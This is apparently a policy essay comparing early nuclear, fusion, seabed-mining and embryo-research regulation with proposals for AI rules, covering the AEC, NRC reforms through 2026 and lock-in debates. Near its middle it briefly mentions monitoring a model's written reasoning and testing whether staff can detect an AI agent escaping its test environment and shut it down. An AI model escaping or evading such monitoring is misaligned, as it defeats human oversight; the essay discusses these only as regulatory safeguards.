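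Under the 1954 Act, the AEC kept making nuclear weapons while also promoting and regulating a civilian industry. Members of Congress had considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies. They decided against it because there were too few nuclear experts to staff both, and because a separate regulator might have worked against the people developing the technology. They thought these concerns outweighed the risk of a conflict of interest.

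Commissioner Libby warned about unnecessary regulation during a discussion of how to organise the new regulatory work. He had no doubt that atomic power was practical, but wondered whether people of his generation would live to see it. Few of his colleagues disagreed. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that the rules should not impose unnecessary limits on private companies. In March 1955, the agency explained its draft rules to four industry groups before making final decisions.

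In 1955 the hazards branch, which had to apply these rules, consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries. Within about a year it had fourteen professionals. Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of regulation, borrowed what he could from the Safeguard Committee, including most of the list of technical information that applicants had to supply.

Price also had to decide which machines needed a licence. The Act covered any device that could make or use a "significant" quantity of nuclear material, but did not define "significant". His staff set the threshold at 100 grams a year, which excluded particle accelerators because they could produce only tiny amounts. It might still have covered ordinary industrial centrifuges, so the staff exempted equipment that could enrich uranium only slightly. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is similar, and Price's experience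 suggests that it will need exceptions from the start. Price's threshold had a better basis than the FRONTIER Act's, though, because AEC experts could say roughly what someone might do with a given weight of plutonium.

General standards for the reactors themselves had to come later. Engineers had been building steel pressure vessels for other industries for decades, yet a professional society that formed a committee on nuclear vessels in 1955 did not add a section to its code until 1963. Until such standards existed, much depended on what the AEC counted as "reasonable assurance" of safety, and this became a public argument within months.

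### The dispute of 1956

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor beside Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A fast breeder turns ordinary uranium into plutonium while it runs, and can produce at least as much fuel as it uses. The proposed reactor would use liquid sodium as coolant, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, and would generate 100 megawatts of electricity. If it turned a third of its heat into electricity, the 1948 rule would have required an empty zone of about 60,000 acres, while the company's site covered 900 acres.

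The government had a small breeder reactor in Idaho, but experience with it was discouraging. In November 1955, part of its core melted during an experiment, in an accident that took about two seconds. The fuel rods had bent as they heated up, which strengthened the chain reaction when it should have weakened. An operator then inserted the control rods by a slow method instead of a fast one.

By June 1956, McCullough chaired the Safeguard Committee, which had merged with another panel in 1953. On 6 June, the committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the company could run the reactor safely at that site. It doubted that experiments could supply the information before the planned opening. Some members wanted a full prototype built in a remote place first.

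Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was one of the optimists, fairly confident that experiments would settle the questions the committee had listed. But he worried that new technologies always produce surprises, often from details that look trivial, and that without a prototype nobody would discover them until the full-sized reactor was running near Detroit.

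On 28 June, Strauss assured a congressional committee that industry was making progress and said he planned to attend the company's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the Safeguard Committee's conclusions while arguing for more research money. He was also worried about safety. Michigan's governor asked for the full report, and the AEC refused. It offered its oversight committee in Congress a copy only if the members kept it confidential, and they declined.

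The AEC's regulatory staff was more hopeful than the outside experts because the company had promised to do the tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a "conditional" construction permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Walker and Wellock conclude that the desire for visible progress outweighed the committee's reservations.

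The majority's decision had some justification. A reactor without fuel cannot melt, and the company still needed a second approval before it could operate. Brooks himself thought that the experts' duty was to be cautious and the commissioners' duty was to decide how much risk to accept. But two-step approval protects the public only if the regulator is willing to refuse at the second step, even after the company has spent its money and the chairman has attended the ceremony. The secrecy was much harder to defend, because outsiders could not judge whether the commissioners had good reasons for overruling their advisers.

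The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose from a plate that engineers had added as a safety precaution. It blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. Brooks had worried about this sort of trivial detail. Very little radioactive material escaped from the building, so the optimists could claim that the plant's defences had worked, at least against an accident of that size.

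### Promotion and regulation in one agency

The AEC's other duties also affected its judgment about safety outside this dispute. In the 1950s it was responsible both for testing nuclear weapons in the open air and for informing the public about the dangers of fallout. It did good research and published much of it, but Mazuzan and Walker find that it consistently chose the most reassuring interpretation of the evidence, which damaged its credibility.

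The AEC did better on limits for workers' exposure to radiation, which it took from an outside group of scientists, the National Committee on Radiation Protection. In 1956 an international committee cut its recommended limit for workers by two-thirds, to 5 rems a year. Strauss was uneasy, although Libby assured him that the AEC could already meet the new limit. The American committee followed, and the AEC then changed its rules, over objections from people who thought the stricter limits unnecessary. An agency with a conflict of interest therefore did reasonably well when somebody else chose the standard. This supports the proposal by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy to keep those who define "safe" for AI separate from everyone with a stake in the answer.

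Congress responded to the breeder dispute in 1957 with three reforms. It gave the Safeguard Committee a permanent basis in law, required the committee to review every reactor application and publish its report, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked all three reforms but accepted them because they were part of the Price-Anderson Act, which also provided the accident insurance that the agency badly wanted for the nuclear industry. Congressional staff also considered splitting the AEC, but again decided that there were not enough qualified people. The agency was not split until the NRC was created.

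### Britain after Windscale

Britain separated the two jobs sooner, but only after an accident. In October 1957 a fire broke out in an air-cooled graphite reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, where the state-owned Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for weapons. Two years earlier, McCullough and colleagues had used this type of reactor as an example of how a core could burn in its own cooling air and send radioactive material out with the exhaust. Operators poured in water, and the fire died down once they had shut off the air. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

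The damage would have been worse without the filters at the top of the chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them during construction, and sceptical engineers called them his folly.

Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had been responsible for the safety of its own reactors. In 1959 Parliament passed a licensing law, and the government set up a nuclear inspectorate outside the Authority, in the Ministry of Power. The country's first commercial nuclear stations opened in 1962, so the inspectorate was in time to license them. But the law exempted the Authority, so the inspectors had no power over the organisation whose reactor had caught fire.

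Both countries therefore had regulators before they had much of a commercial industry. American experts were at work ten years before the Windscale accident, which led Britain to set up an independent inspectorate two years later. The early start gave the United States better technical review, but it did not get an independent regulator until a decade and a half after Britain did.

### What the precedent supports

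The history is good evidence for a small expert body that reviews dangerous projects before anybody can license them. The Safeguard Committee cost little, began before the science was complete, and had its methods ready when private companies entered the industry. Its most useful habit, trying to think of a worse accident than a project's developers had, would also be easy to copy. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, but no official has to review them this way.

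The committee had a great advantage, however, because it worked for the AEC, which owned the technology and could withhold fuel from a college or cancel one of its own reactors. AI companies own their models and most of the computers that run them, and the American testing institute sees only what they agree to show it. Advice from a similar group of experts would be much easier to ignore unless Congress gave the group a right of access and gave somebody the power to act on its findings.

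The committee also had working reactors, including an expendable one it could blow up. Researchers can likewise provoke failures in existing AI models, but engineers had a clearer idea of what carried over from a small reactor to a large one. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor depends mainly on its power and how long it has been running, so the committee could estimate the most that might escape and convert that into a distance in miles. Nobody has a formula like R = 0.01√P for the harm an AI model could do. Estimates of the maximum credible accident for a new model would be much closer to guesswork, and two honest experts might disagree by a factor of a million.

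The 1956 dispute is relevant to where Congress puts an AI regulator. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, and the government is as anxious to stay ahead of China in AI as the AEC was to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in reactors. A shortage of experts may again be a good reason not to create two agencies. If so, the most important 1957 reform is the duty to publish the technical experts' advice, so that officials who overrule them have to do it in public.

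## Whether early rules improve a technology or lock in the wrong design

American utilities settled on water-cooled nuclear reactors before regulators wrote most of the rules for licensing them, so most of those rules could not have caused the choice. Critics of early regulation often say that officials froze the reactor's design too soon. They can point out that every commercial power reactor now running in the United States uses ordinary water as its coolant, that some engineers think other designs would have been better, and that the licensing rules described water-cooled plants in detail for half a century.

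### How water won

Engineers call ordinary water "light" to distinguish it from heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Light water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split uranium-235 than natural uranium. Reactors that use heavy water, or graphite with gas cooling, can run on natural uranium. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

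The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), described reactor development as a case of lock-in, in which an early design persists because switching has become too costly. The more often companies build a design, the cheaper and better understood it becomes, so a design with a head start can become the standard even if a rival is better.

Suppose the unit cost of a design falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles. The first unit of design A costs 100, and the first unit of design B costs 90. If the armed forces have already paid for eight units of A, the eighth costs 100 × 0.9³, or about 73. A utility comparing 73 with 90 will buy A, although the eighth unit of B would have cost only about 66. Somebody would have to pay extra for roughly the first four units of B before B became cheaper, and no single utility has much reason to do that.

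In Cowan's account, the US Navy provided the head start. Admiral Hyman Rickover needed a compact reactor for submarines and chose pressurised water. The navy's second nuclear submarine used liquid sodium as its coolant, but the sodium leaked and the navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, Rickover's team based Shippingport on a reactor design for an aircraft carrier. Milton Shaw, who led that team, became head of reactor development at the AEC in 1964, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*.

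Subsidies widened light-water reactors' lead. The Atomic Energy Commission enriched uranium in plants it had built for weapons and paid for much of the research on civilian reactors. From 1958 the United States offered European countries loans and fuel if they bought American designs. Manufacturers also subsidised light-water reactors. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant at a fixed price, and Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost heavily on these contracts, but utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, nearly all of them light-water.

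Safety regulators seem to have had little to do with the dominance of light-water reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission approved a sodium-cooled breeder reactor near Detroit despite its own experts' doubts, and its demonstration programme paid for several other unusual designs. France, where American regulators had no authority, abandoned its gas-cooled reactors for American-style light-water reactors in 1969.

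Light water was less clearly the wrong choice than Cowan's article suggests. He wrote that it was considered inferior, but nobody has built the competing designs in comparable numbers. Britain did build a fleet of advanced gas-cooled reactors, and several finished years late and far over budget.

The story is therefore good evidence that early decisions can lock in a technology, but not that early safety rules do. The government had much more influence as a customer and funder than as a regulator. If the same is true of AI, military contracts could do more than a small regulator to determine which kinds of systems survive.

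### Rules written around one reactor

Regulators wrote rules for water-cooled reactors after utilities had chosen them. In 1971 the AEC adopted 55 general design criteria, which set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already approved. The criteria were only guidance for other types of reactor, so they did not prohibit those designs. But a company proposing one had to work out with the regulator's staff which criteria applied and what should replace the others.

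Some of the criteria would make sense for almost any reactor. Criterion 11 requires the self-weakening chain reaction that Teller's committee had preferred. The Chernobyl reactor could not have met the American criterion, because under some conditions its chain reaction grew stronger when its cooling water boiled away. The requirement is probably the best example of an early safety idea that improved a technology.

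Even this criterion had a drawback. Canada's heavy-water reactors have a milder form of the same weakness, which their designers handle with two independent rapid-shutdown systems. When the Canadian manufacturer hoped to sell to American utilities in the early 2000s, it changed the physics of its new reactor, partly to make approval easier.

Other rules fitted only one kind of plant. Criterion 28 required designers to analyse what would happen if a control rod shot out of the core or dropped from it, which may not be the most relevant accident in a reactor that controls its power differently. A rule from the end of 1973 limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) during a loss of coolant. That limit is sensible for zirconium alloy, which reacts quickly with steam when too hot, but meaningless for a reactor whose fuel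 is dissolved in molten salt and has no tubes around it.

The NRC calls permission to depart from such a rule an exemption. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has described exemptions as "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The rule listing the technical information an applicant must submit has mostly stayed the same since 1968, and it still refers to loss-of-coolant accidents and containment in terms that suit water reactors.

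Unusual designs could still win approval. The AEC licensed Fort St. Vrain, a helium-cooled plant in Colorado, in 1973, though it ran poorly and closed in 1989. In 2023, after a review of about two years, the NRC permitted Kairos Power to build a small molten-salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee. In 2022 it had rejected an application from Oklo, a company developing small fast reactors, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents, which would be a problem under any sensible rules.

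### Repairs to the rulebook

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would work for many kinds of reactor. The agency approved those rules, Part 53 of its regulations, on 25 March 2026. That was more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC called Part 53 the first new reactor licensing framework in decades. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, were largely tailored to large light-water plants. Part 53 is voluntary, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes, so a company can still use an older route.

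Fifty-five years passed between the general design criteria and Part 53, partly because for much of that time hardly anyone in the United States wanted to buy a new reactor of any kind. But the delay also shows how little pressure there may be to correct a rule that suits every existing licence-holder.

Trump's 2025 order to rewrite the NRC's regulations, Executive Order 14300, led to much broader changes. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* reported in September 2026 that the agency had nearly finished proposing the necessary rules. Many were still not final by early December:

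| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, the optional route for advanced reactors | Final, in force since 29 April 2026 |
| Reuse of safety data from military and Energy Department projects | Final in October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Narrower reviews by the outside safety committee | Takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December |
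| Part 57, for microreactors | Proposed; comments closed on 15 June 2026 |
| July package on licensing, oversight and sites | Proposed; final review expected around the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| New radiation protection rule | Proposed on 1 July 2026 |

Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* gives the date Part 53 took effect. The overhaul that trade journals reported on 11 September may be a later stage of the July package. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, described the overhaul as covering existing plants and new applicants, as the July package does.

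The 553-page July package combines 17 measures. It would let applicants depart from the general design criteria without a separate exemption if they explained why in the licence application. Designers could replace the control accident in Criterion 28 with the one most relevant to their reactor. The NRC would also remove much of the wording that assumes a light-water reactor, and make it harder for officials to demand design changes after construction begins.

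Part 57 is for very small reactors that companies hope to build in factories. The NRC expects to license some of them within 6 to 12 months. *NRC Part 57*, a newsletter by genathekernel that still described the rule as a proposal in mid-October, gives the current average as two to four years. A developer could get one standard design approved and reuse it at many sites, so officials would not have to answer the same design questions each time.

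The government has been running a rough experiment in developing reactors without the NRC. In August 2025 the Energy Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies to build test reactors under its own authorisation instead of an NRC licence. On 4 June 2026 one of them, built by Antares Nuclear, achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The energy secretary called it the first new privately developed non-light-water reactor to do so in the country in more than four decades. By late November seven new microreactor designs had reached that stage during the year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

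This is fairly strong evidence that the licensing system had been slowing down experiments, but much weaker evidence about commercial power, because the seven tests concerned basic physics and the next step is to produce sustained power. Two of the tests were part of a government programme of experiments in Nevada, separate from the pilot scheme. The companies in the scheme also had a regulator of sorts in the Energy Department, which reviews a preliminary and then a final safety analysis before checking that the reactor is ready to start. The arrangement resembles the AEC's control over its own test reactors in the 1950s, and suggests that a government can allow faster experiments without abandoning review.

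### Did the NRC stop nuclear building?

Reactor orders in the United States began to collapse just as the NRC opened, which complicates the charge that the agency halted construction. American companies had built reactors in large numbers under the AEC, and building almost stopped after Congress created the NRC. But utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, when high inflation and interest rates were also making large projects harder to finance.

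The NRC did not usually refuse permission in later years either. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 large reactors. Only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have gone into service. Utilities abandoned two others in South Carolina during construction and never properly started building the remaining ten. Cost was the main obstacle, so critics of regulation have to argue that it made reactors too expensive.

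*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight cost is the cost of building a plant, excluding interest during construction. For American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, it rose from roughly $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is an increase from well under $1 billion to about $2 billion. Plants still under construction at the time of the accident often cost much more.

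Much of the early increase in American reactor costs happened before the NRC existed, although regulators at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, were already tightening their requirements. Costs were more stable in some other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half over several decades. That decline would be hard to explain if strict regulation inevitably made reactors expensive. South Korea built similar plants repeatedly with experienced teams, while American utilities hired many different firms and kept changing the design.

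Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, one of the largest costs of a delay, and that no one had independently audited the Korean figures. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the country's savings may have come from weak checks.

Lovering and colleagues could compare countries but could not say how much of the American cost increase came from safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate that share in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* by breaking the cost of American plants into separate items and examining why each had become more expensive. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising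 workers, and roughly 30 percent was related to safety. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were as little as one-thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected.

Thirty percent is a large share of the increase, but not most of it, and it is hard to separate from the rest. When a new rule forces engineers to move pipes in a half-built plant, workers wait, supervisors stay longer and the lender charges more interest. An accountant might record these costs as poor productivity. But managers of a badly run project can also blame the regulator for changes the project would have needed anyway.

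The two new reactors at Vogtle cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The builders needed the NRC's approval for design changes, some of which the NRC now accepts may not have mattered for safety. But the builders had also started with an unfinished design and inexperienced suppliers, and their main contractor went bankrupt. The evidence supports the claim that regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive, particularly when requirements changed during construction, but not that regulation alone ended the industry.

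### What the rules bought

Some expensive requirements had good reasons. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled important safety equipment, including backups that were supposed to be independent, because their cables ran close together. The NRC later required better separation and fire protection. Refitting older plants was costly, but it addressed a hazard that had already caused a serious failure.

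American commercial reactors have run for a combined 5,000 years or so without an accident that released radiation on the scale of Chernobyl. From that record alone, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of such accidents is below about 3 per 5,000 years of reactor operation. With 94 reactors running, this would still allow one about every 18 years. Engineers have much better reasons to think the true risk is lower, but those reasons depend on analyses, inspections and reports of near misses, which need an independent and competent regulator.

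Critics of the current reforms worry about the NRC's independence. In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs in the 2027 budget year, according to FedScoop. In May, senators asked whether staff cuts combined with deadlines would lead to skipped steps.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies also opposed the rule that lets companies reuse data from military and Energy Department reactors. Opponents worried that some of the data could be secret and that those departments accept different risks. The NRC says the rule gives applicants another way to demonstrate safety, and that the agency will still review each application independently. That is reasonable in principle, but a reviewer with many applications and a fixed deadline may find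 it hard to reopen a question that another department has already settled.

The reforms would also reduce some direct checks. The July package would let the NRC stop overseeing suppliers in some cases, which looks risky after the South Korean forgeries. Plant owners could make more low-risk changes without asking the NRC first. Fewer checks may free inspectors to focus on larger hazards, but only if the agency keeps enough experienced ones.

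In November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee. The advisory committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research. It could no longer recommend a new rule and expect a response within 90 days. The committee's chairman supported the change, but the expected savings are less than $400,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That is a small saving in return for weakening one of the few groups whose job is to notice what the agency has missed.

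Public objections had some effect. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC had planned to restrict people without lawyers in contested hearings but dropped the idea in its final rule. It is too early to know whether the reforms as a whole have made reactors less safe. An agency can remove useful requirements along with pointless ones, and it may take decades to find out which were useful.

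### Outcome rules and design rules

A regulator can require a company to show a certain result or tell it how to build the machine. The proposed Part 57 would do both. Applicants would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem. The 1948 distance rule allowed about 300 times that dose. Part 57 would also limit the reactor to 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

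The dose limit is an outcome rule, so designers can meet it with thick walls, small cores or better fuel. The fuel limit is closer to a design rule. It might exclude a safe reactor with 12 tonnes of fuel, but an inspector can check it from delivery records, while checking the dose requires a long chain of calculations. The NRC sees the fuel limit as an extra layer of defence, and has asked whether a performance test should replace it. A computing threshold for AI models is a similar proxy, because it is easier to check than danger but only loosely related to it.

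Outcome rules give designers more freedom but require more judgment from the regulator, which still has to decide which accidents a reactor must withstand. Part 57 would let applicants choose a method that leaves out physically unrealistic accidents, and officials would have to judge what counts as unrealistic. The AEC had the same difficulty at Elk River in 1958. A regulator that loses its experienced staff may therefore be less able to use outcome rules just as it adopts more of them.

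A law that required AI developers to monitor a model's written reasoning would be a design rule. It might be useful now and pointless in five years if developers switched to models that do not reason in words. A law could instead require a company to show that its staff can detect an agent's escape from its test environment and shut the agent down within ten minutes. Examiners could stage an escape and time the response, whatever kind of model was involved.

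Many of the most important outcomes are very hard to test. Nobody can yet prove that a model will never help someone make a pathogen, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. An early AI regulator could avoid this by requiring a written safety case without prescribing the method, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its hazards summary reports. Such a rule is unlikely to lock in a design, but it again leaves much to officials' discretion.

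Better evidence on the nuclear case should arrive over the next decade. If design-specific rules were the main obstacle to reactors other than light-water ones, companies using Part 53 and Part 57 should obtain licences for them and sell them at competitive prices. If they obtain licences but customers still prefer light-water reactors, costs and experience were probably more important. Evidence from abroad currently supports the second explanation. China and Russia have their own regulators, and although China has built a gas-cooled plant and Russia runs sodium-cooled ones, both still build mostly light-water reactors.

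An AI regulator could collect similar evidence from the start by recording every request for an exemption. A growing number of requests from developers with safer but unfamiliar systems would suggest that its rules were locking in an old design. The rules would probably be making the technology safer if developers instead changed their systems to pass its tests, and serious incidents then became rarer at the companies it regulated than at others.

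## Regulators and rules that came before their technology

Nuclear history is poor evidence about rules that come before a technology, because the AEC always had working reactors to examine and wrote most of its detailed rules after utilities had chosen a design. In other fields, governments have acted much earlier. The United States decided how to license fusion power stations before anyone had finished one. Most of the world's countries set up an authority to control an undersea mining industry that still does not exist. Britain limited how long scientists could grow human embryos decades before anyone could reach the limit. In passenger spaceflight, by contrast, Congress stopped the regulator from writing most rules to protect the people on board. AI now has its own short record, in the European Union's AI Act and rules that depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model.

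### Fusion under the lighter rules

Laboratories have for decades run fusion machines, which join light atomic nuclei rather than splitting heavy ones as fission reactors do. The US Energy Department treated a large fusion machine at Princeton as a radiological facility instead of a reactor, partly because it held no more than 5 grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen (Clean Air Task Force, *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States*, 2026).

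The NRC took up commercial fusion in 2009, when nobody had sold power from a fusion machine. The commissioners claimed authority over it but told their staff not to spend much on rules until the technology's arrival was easier to predict, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). This was a good decision by Collingridge's standard, because it settled who would be in charge, cost almost nothing and would have been easy to reverse.

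The 2019 law that led to Part 53 forced the pace, because it also covered fusion and gave the NRC until the end of 2027. In January 2023 the NRC's staff offered the commissioners three options:

- Apply the rules for fission reactors.
- Apply the much lighter rules for "byproduct material", which cover radioactive material in hospitals, industrial gauges and particle accelerators.
- Start with the lighter rules, but write criteria for moving more hazardous machines to the reactor rules.

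The staff recommended the third option. But in April 2023 the commissioners unanimously chose the lighter rules, which fusion developers had lobbied for, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*. Congress wrote the choice into law the following year.

The physics supports the commissioners, because a fusion machine has no chain reaction that could run away, and the fusion stops if the controls fail. The machine's structure stays warm after shutdown, but the NRC does not expect it to need emergency cooling. Fusion therefore lacks the two fission hazards that Teller's committee understood best. The remaining hazards are the tritium, the radiation during operation, and the parts that neutrons make radioactive.

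An operator with more than 20,000 curies of loose tritium, about 2 grams, would have to write an emergency plan or show that an accident would expose nobody outside the site to more than 1 rem. Companies have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies at a commercial plant, or 250 to 500 times that threshold. Officials would check the operator's equipment, training and radiation controls, but would not independently confirm the machine's design as they would a reactor's.

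The lighter rules don't specify when a machine is too hazardous for them. The NRC chose them partly because it expects accidents at the machines now under development to cause doses below 1 rem, but an operator who could not show this could still get a licence under the same rules by writing an emergency plan. The staff's preferred option would have included criteria for moving such a machine to stricter rules. The commissioners instead told the staff to alert them if a design had hazards "sufficiently beyond" those of near-term machines, and did not define "sufficiently". Regulators can add conditions to any licence, so the gap may never matter, but it postpones the most important judgment until companies have spent billions of dollars.

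The NRC published its proposed rule in February 2026, and Clean Air Task Force expects a final version in 2027. Meanwhile, 40 states can license byproduct material under agreements with the NRC, and some have begun doing so for fusion. *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Washington State gave Helion two licences in June. Helion says these make it the first in the world with the approvals it needs to build and operate a fusion power plant. Tennessee adopted the first state rule specifically for fusion the same month and had issued a licence under it by September. *New Mexico Agency Backs Pacific Fusion Radioactive Materials License* (Proctor, 2026) reports that New Mexico approved a licence for Pacific Fusion in November.

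None of these companies is selling fusion power yet. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of the best-funded, plans to switch on its test machine in 2027 and connect a plant in Virginia to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura* (2026). The rules will probably be ready in time, but nobody will know for years whether they were strict enough.

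### A seabed authority without a mining code

The crew of HMS Challenger discovered lumps of metal-rich rock on the deep ocean floor in 1873. These nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies raised hundreds of tonnes of them in trials in the 1970s, and many governments expected an industry to follow soon. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982, declared the seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of humankind. When the convention came into force in November 1994, it created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there.

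On paper the Authority is powerful. A company needs a contract from it and the sponsorship of a member state even to explore. The Authority can set environmental rules and must share any mining profits fairly among countries. It also has a commercial arm, the Enterprise, which is supposed to mine on humanity's behalf. If the Enterprise ever starts work, the Authority will have the AEC's old problem of regulating an activity it also carries out.

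The Authority adopted rules for exploring three kinds of deposit, in 2000, 2010 and 2012. The rules for mining were still a draft when its members met in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, used a clause in the Authority's founding agreements that gave members two years to finish the rules, but they missed the 2023 deadline.

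Part of the reason is ignorance. In July, delegates were trying to work out how to charge miners for environmental damage, and one observer asked, "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" Politics is probably at least as important. The Authority has more than 170 members and tries to decide by consensus, but 46 countries now support a moratorium or pause, and a country that wants no mining has little reason to help complete a code that would permit it.

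The delay has had drawbacks even for people who oppose mining. The chair of the Authority's technical commission reported that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned, and that the contractors blamed the lack of mining rules. The Authority also gets much of its information about deep-sea life from exploration, so it will take longer to learn what mining would destroy.

A company can also try to bypass the Authority. The United States never joined the convention and has its own 1980 law on seabed mining. It hardly used that law until April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied under American law to mine in international waters. It expected a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).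 The Authority's secretary-general has said that mining without its approval would violate international law. When the Authority asked its contractors whether they were complying with its rules, two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal, which in July told it to explain its procedures to them.

In November the US government also leased more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for exploration. The Authority has no jurisdiction in these American waters. No commercial seabed mine had yet opened anywhere, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026).

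The Authority has done badly as a regulator that was supposed to be ready when its industry arrived. After three decades, it still has no rules for commercial seabed mining, the activity it exists to control. Opponents of mining could call 32 years without a commercial mine a success. The Authority may have contributed to that, but metal prices and the difficulty of working under several kilometres of water probably mattered more. An international AI agency could also fail to have rules ready if its members disagreed about whether advanced AI should exist at all, and if one of the leading countries stayed outside.

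### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. The procedure left doctors with spare embryos, and the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what scientists should be allowed to do with them. Her 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a limit of 14 days on growing an embryo in the laboratory. Two medical organisations ran a voluntary licensing body from 1985, while Parliament debated the issue. A 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research.

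The law requires scientists to stop research on an embryo after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form, and after this stage an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Warnock admitted that a different number was possible but thought the law needed a clear one because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

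In 1990 nobody could grow a human embryo for two weeks. *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, says that growing one past 14 days would have been "a purely imaginary notion" to the people who drafted the law setting the 14-day limit. The limit therefore stopped no experiments for about 25 years. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for about 13 days and ended the experiments because of the limit. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages*.

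The 14-day limit is an early example of a trigger rule, a duty that a legislature writes in advance but that applies only once a technology reaches a stated size or ability. It worked unusually well, and most countries that allow embryo research adopted it. Scientists knew decades ahead where they would have to stop, which also assured opponents that the research had a limit. The HFEA had plenty to do in the meantime because it inspected IVF clinics from the beginning.

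The 14-day rule lasted partly because embryos develop at about the same rate as they did in 1990, whatever equipment the laboratory has. The limit therefore still marks the stage of development that Warnock's committee cared about.

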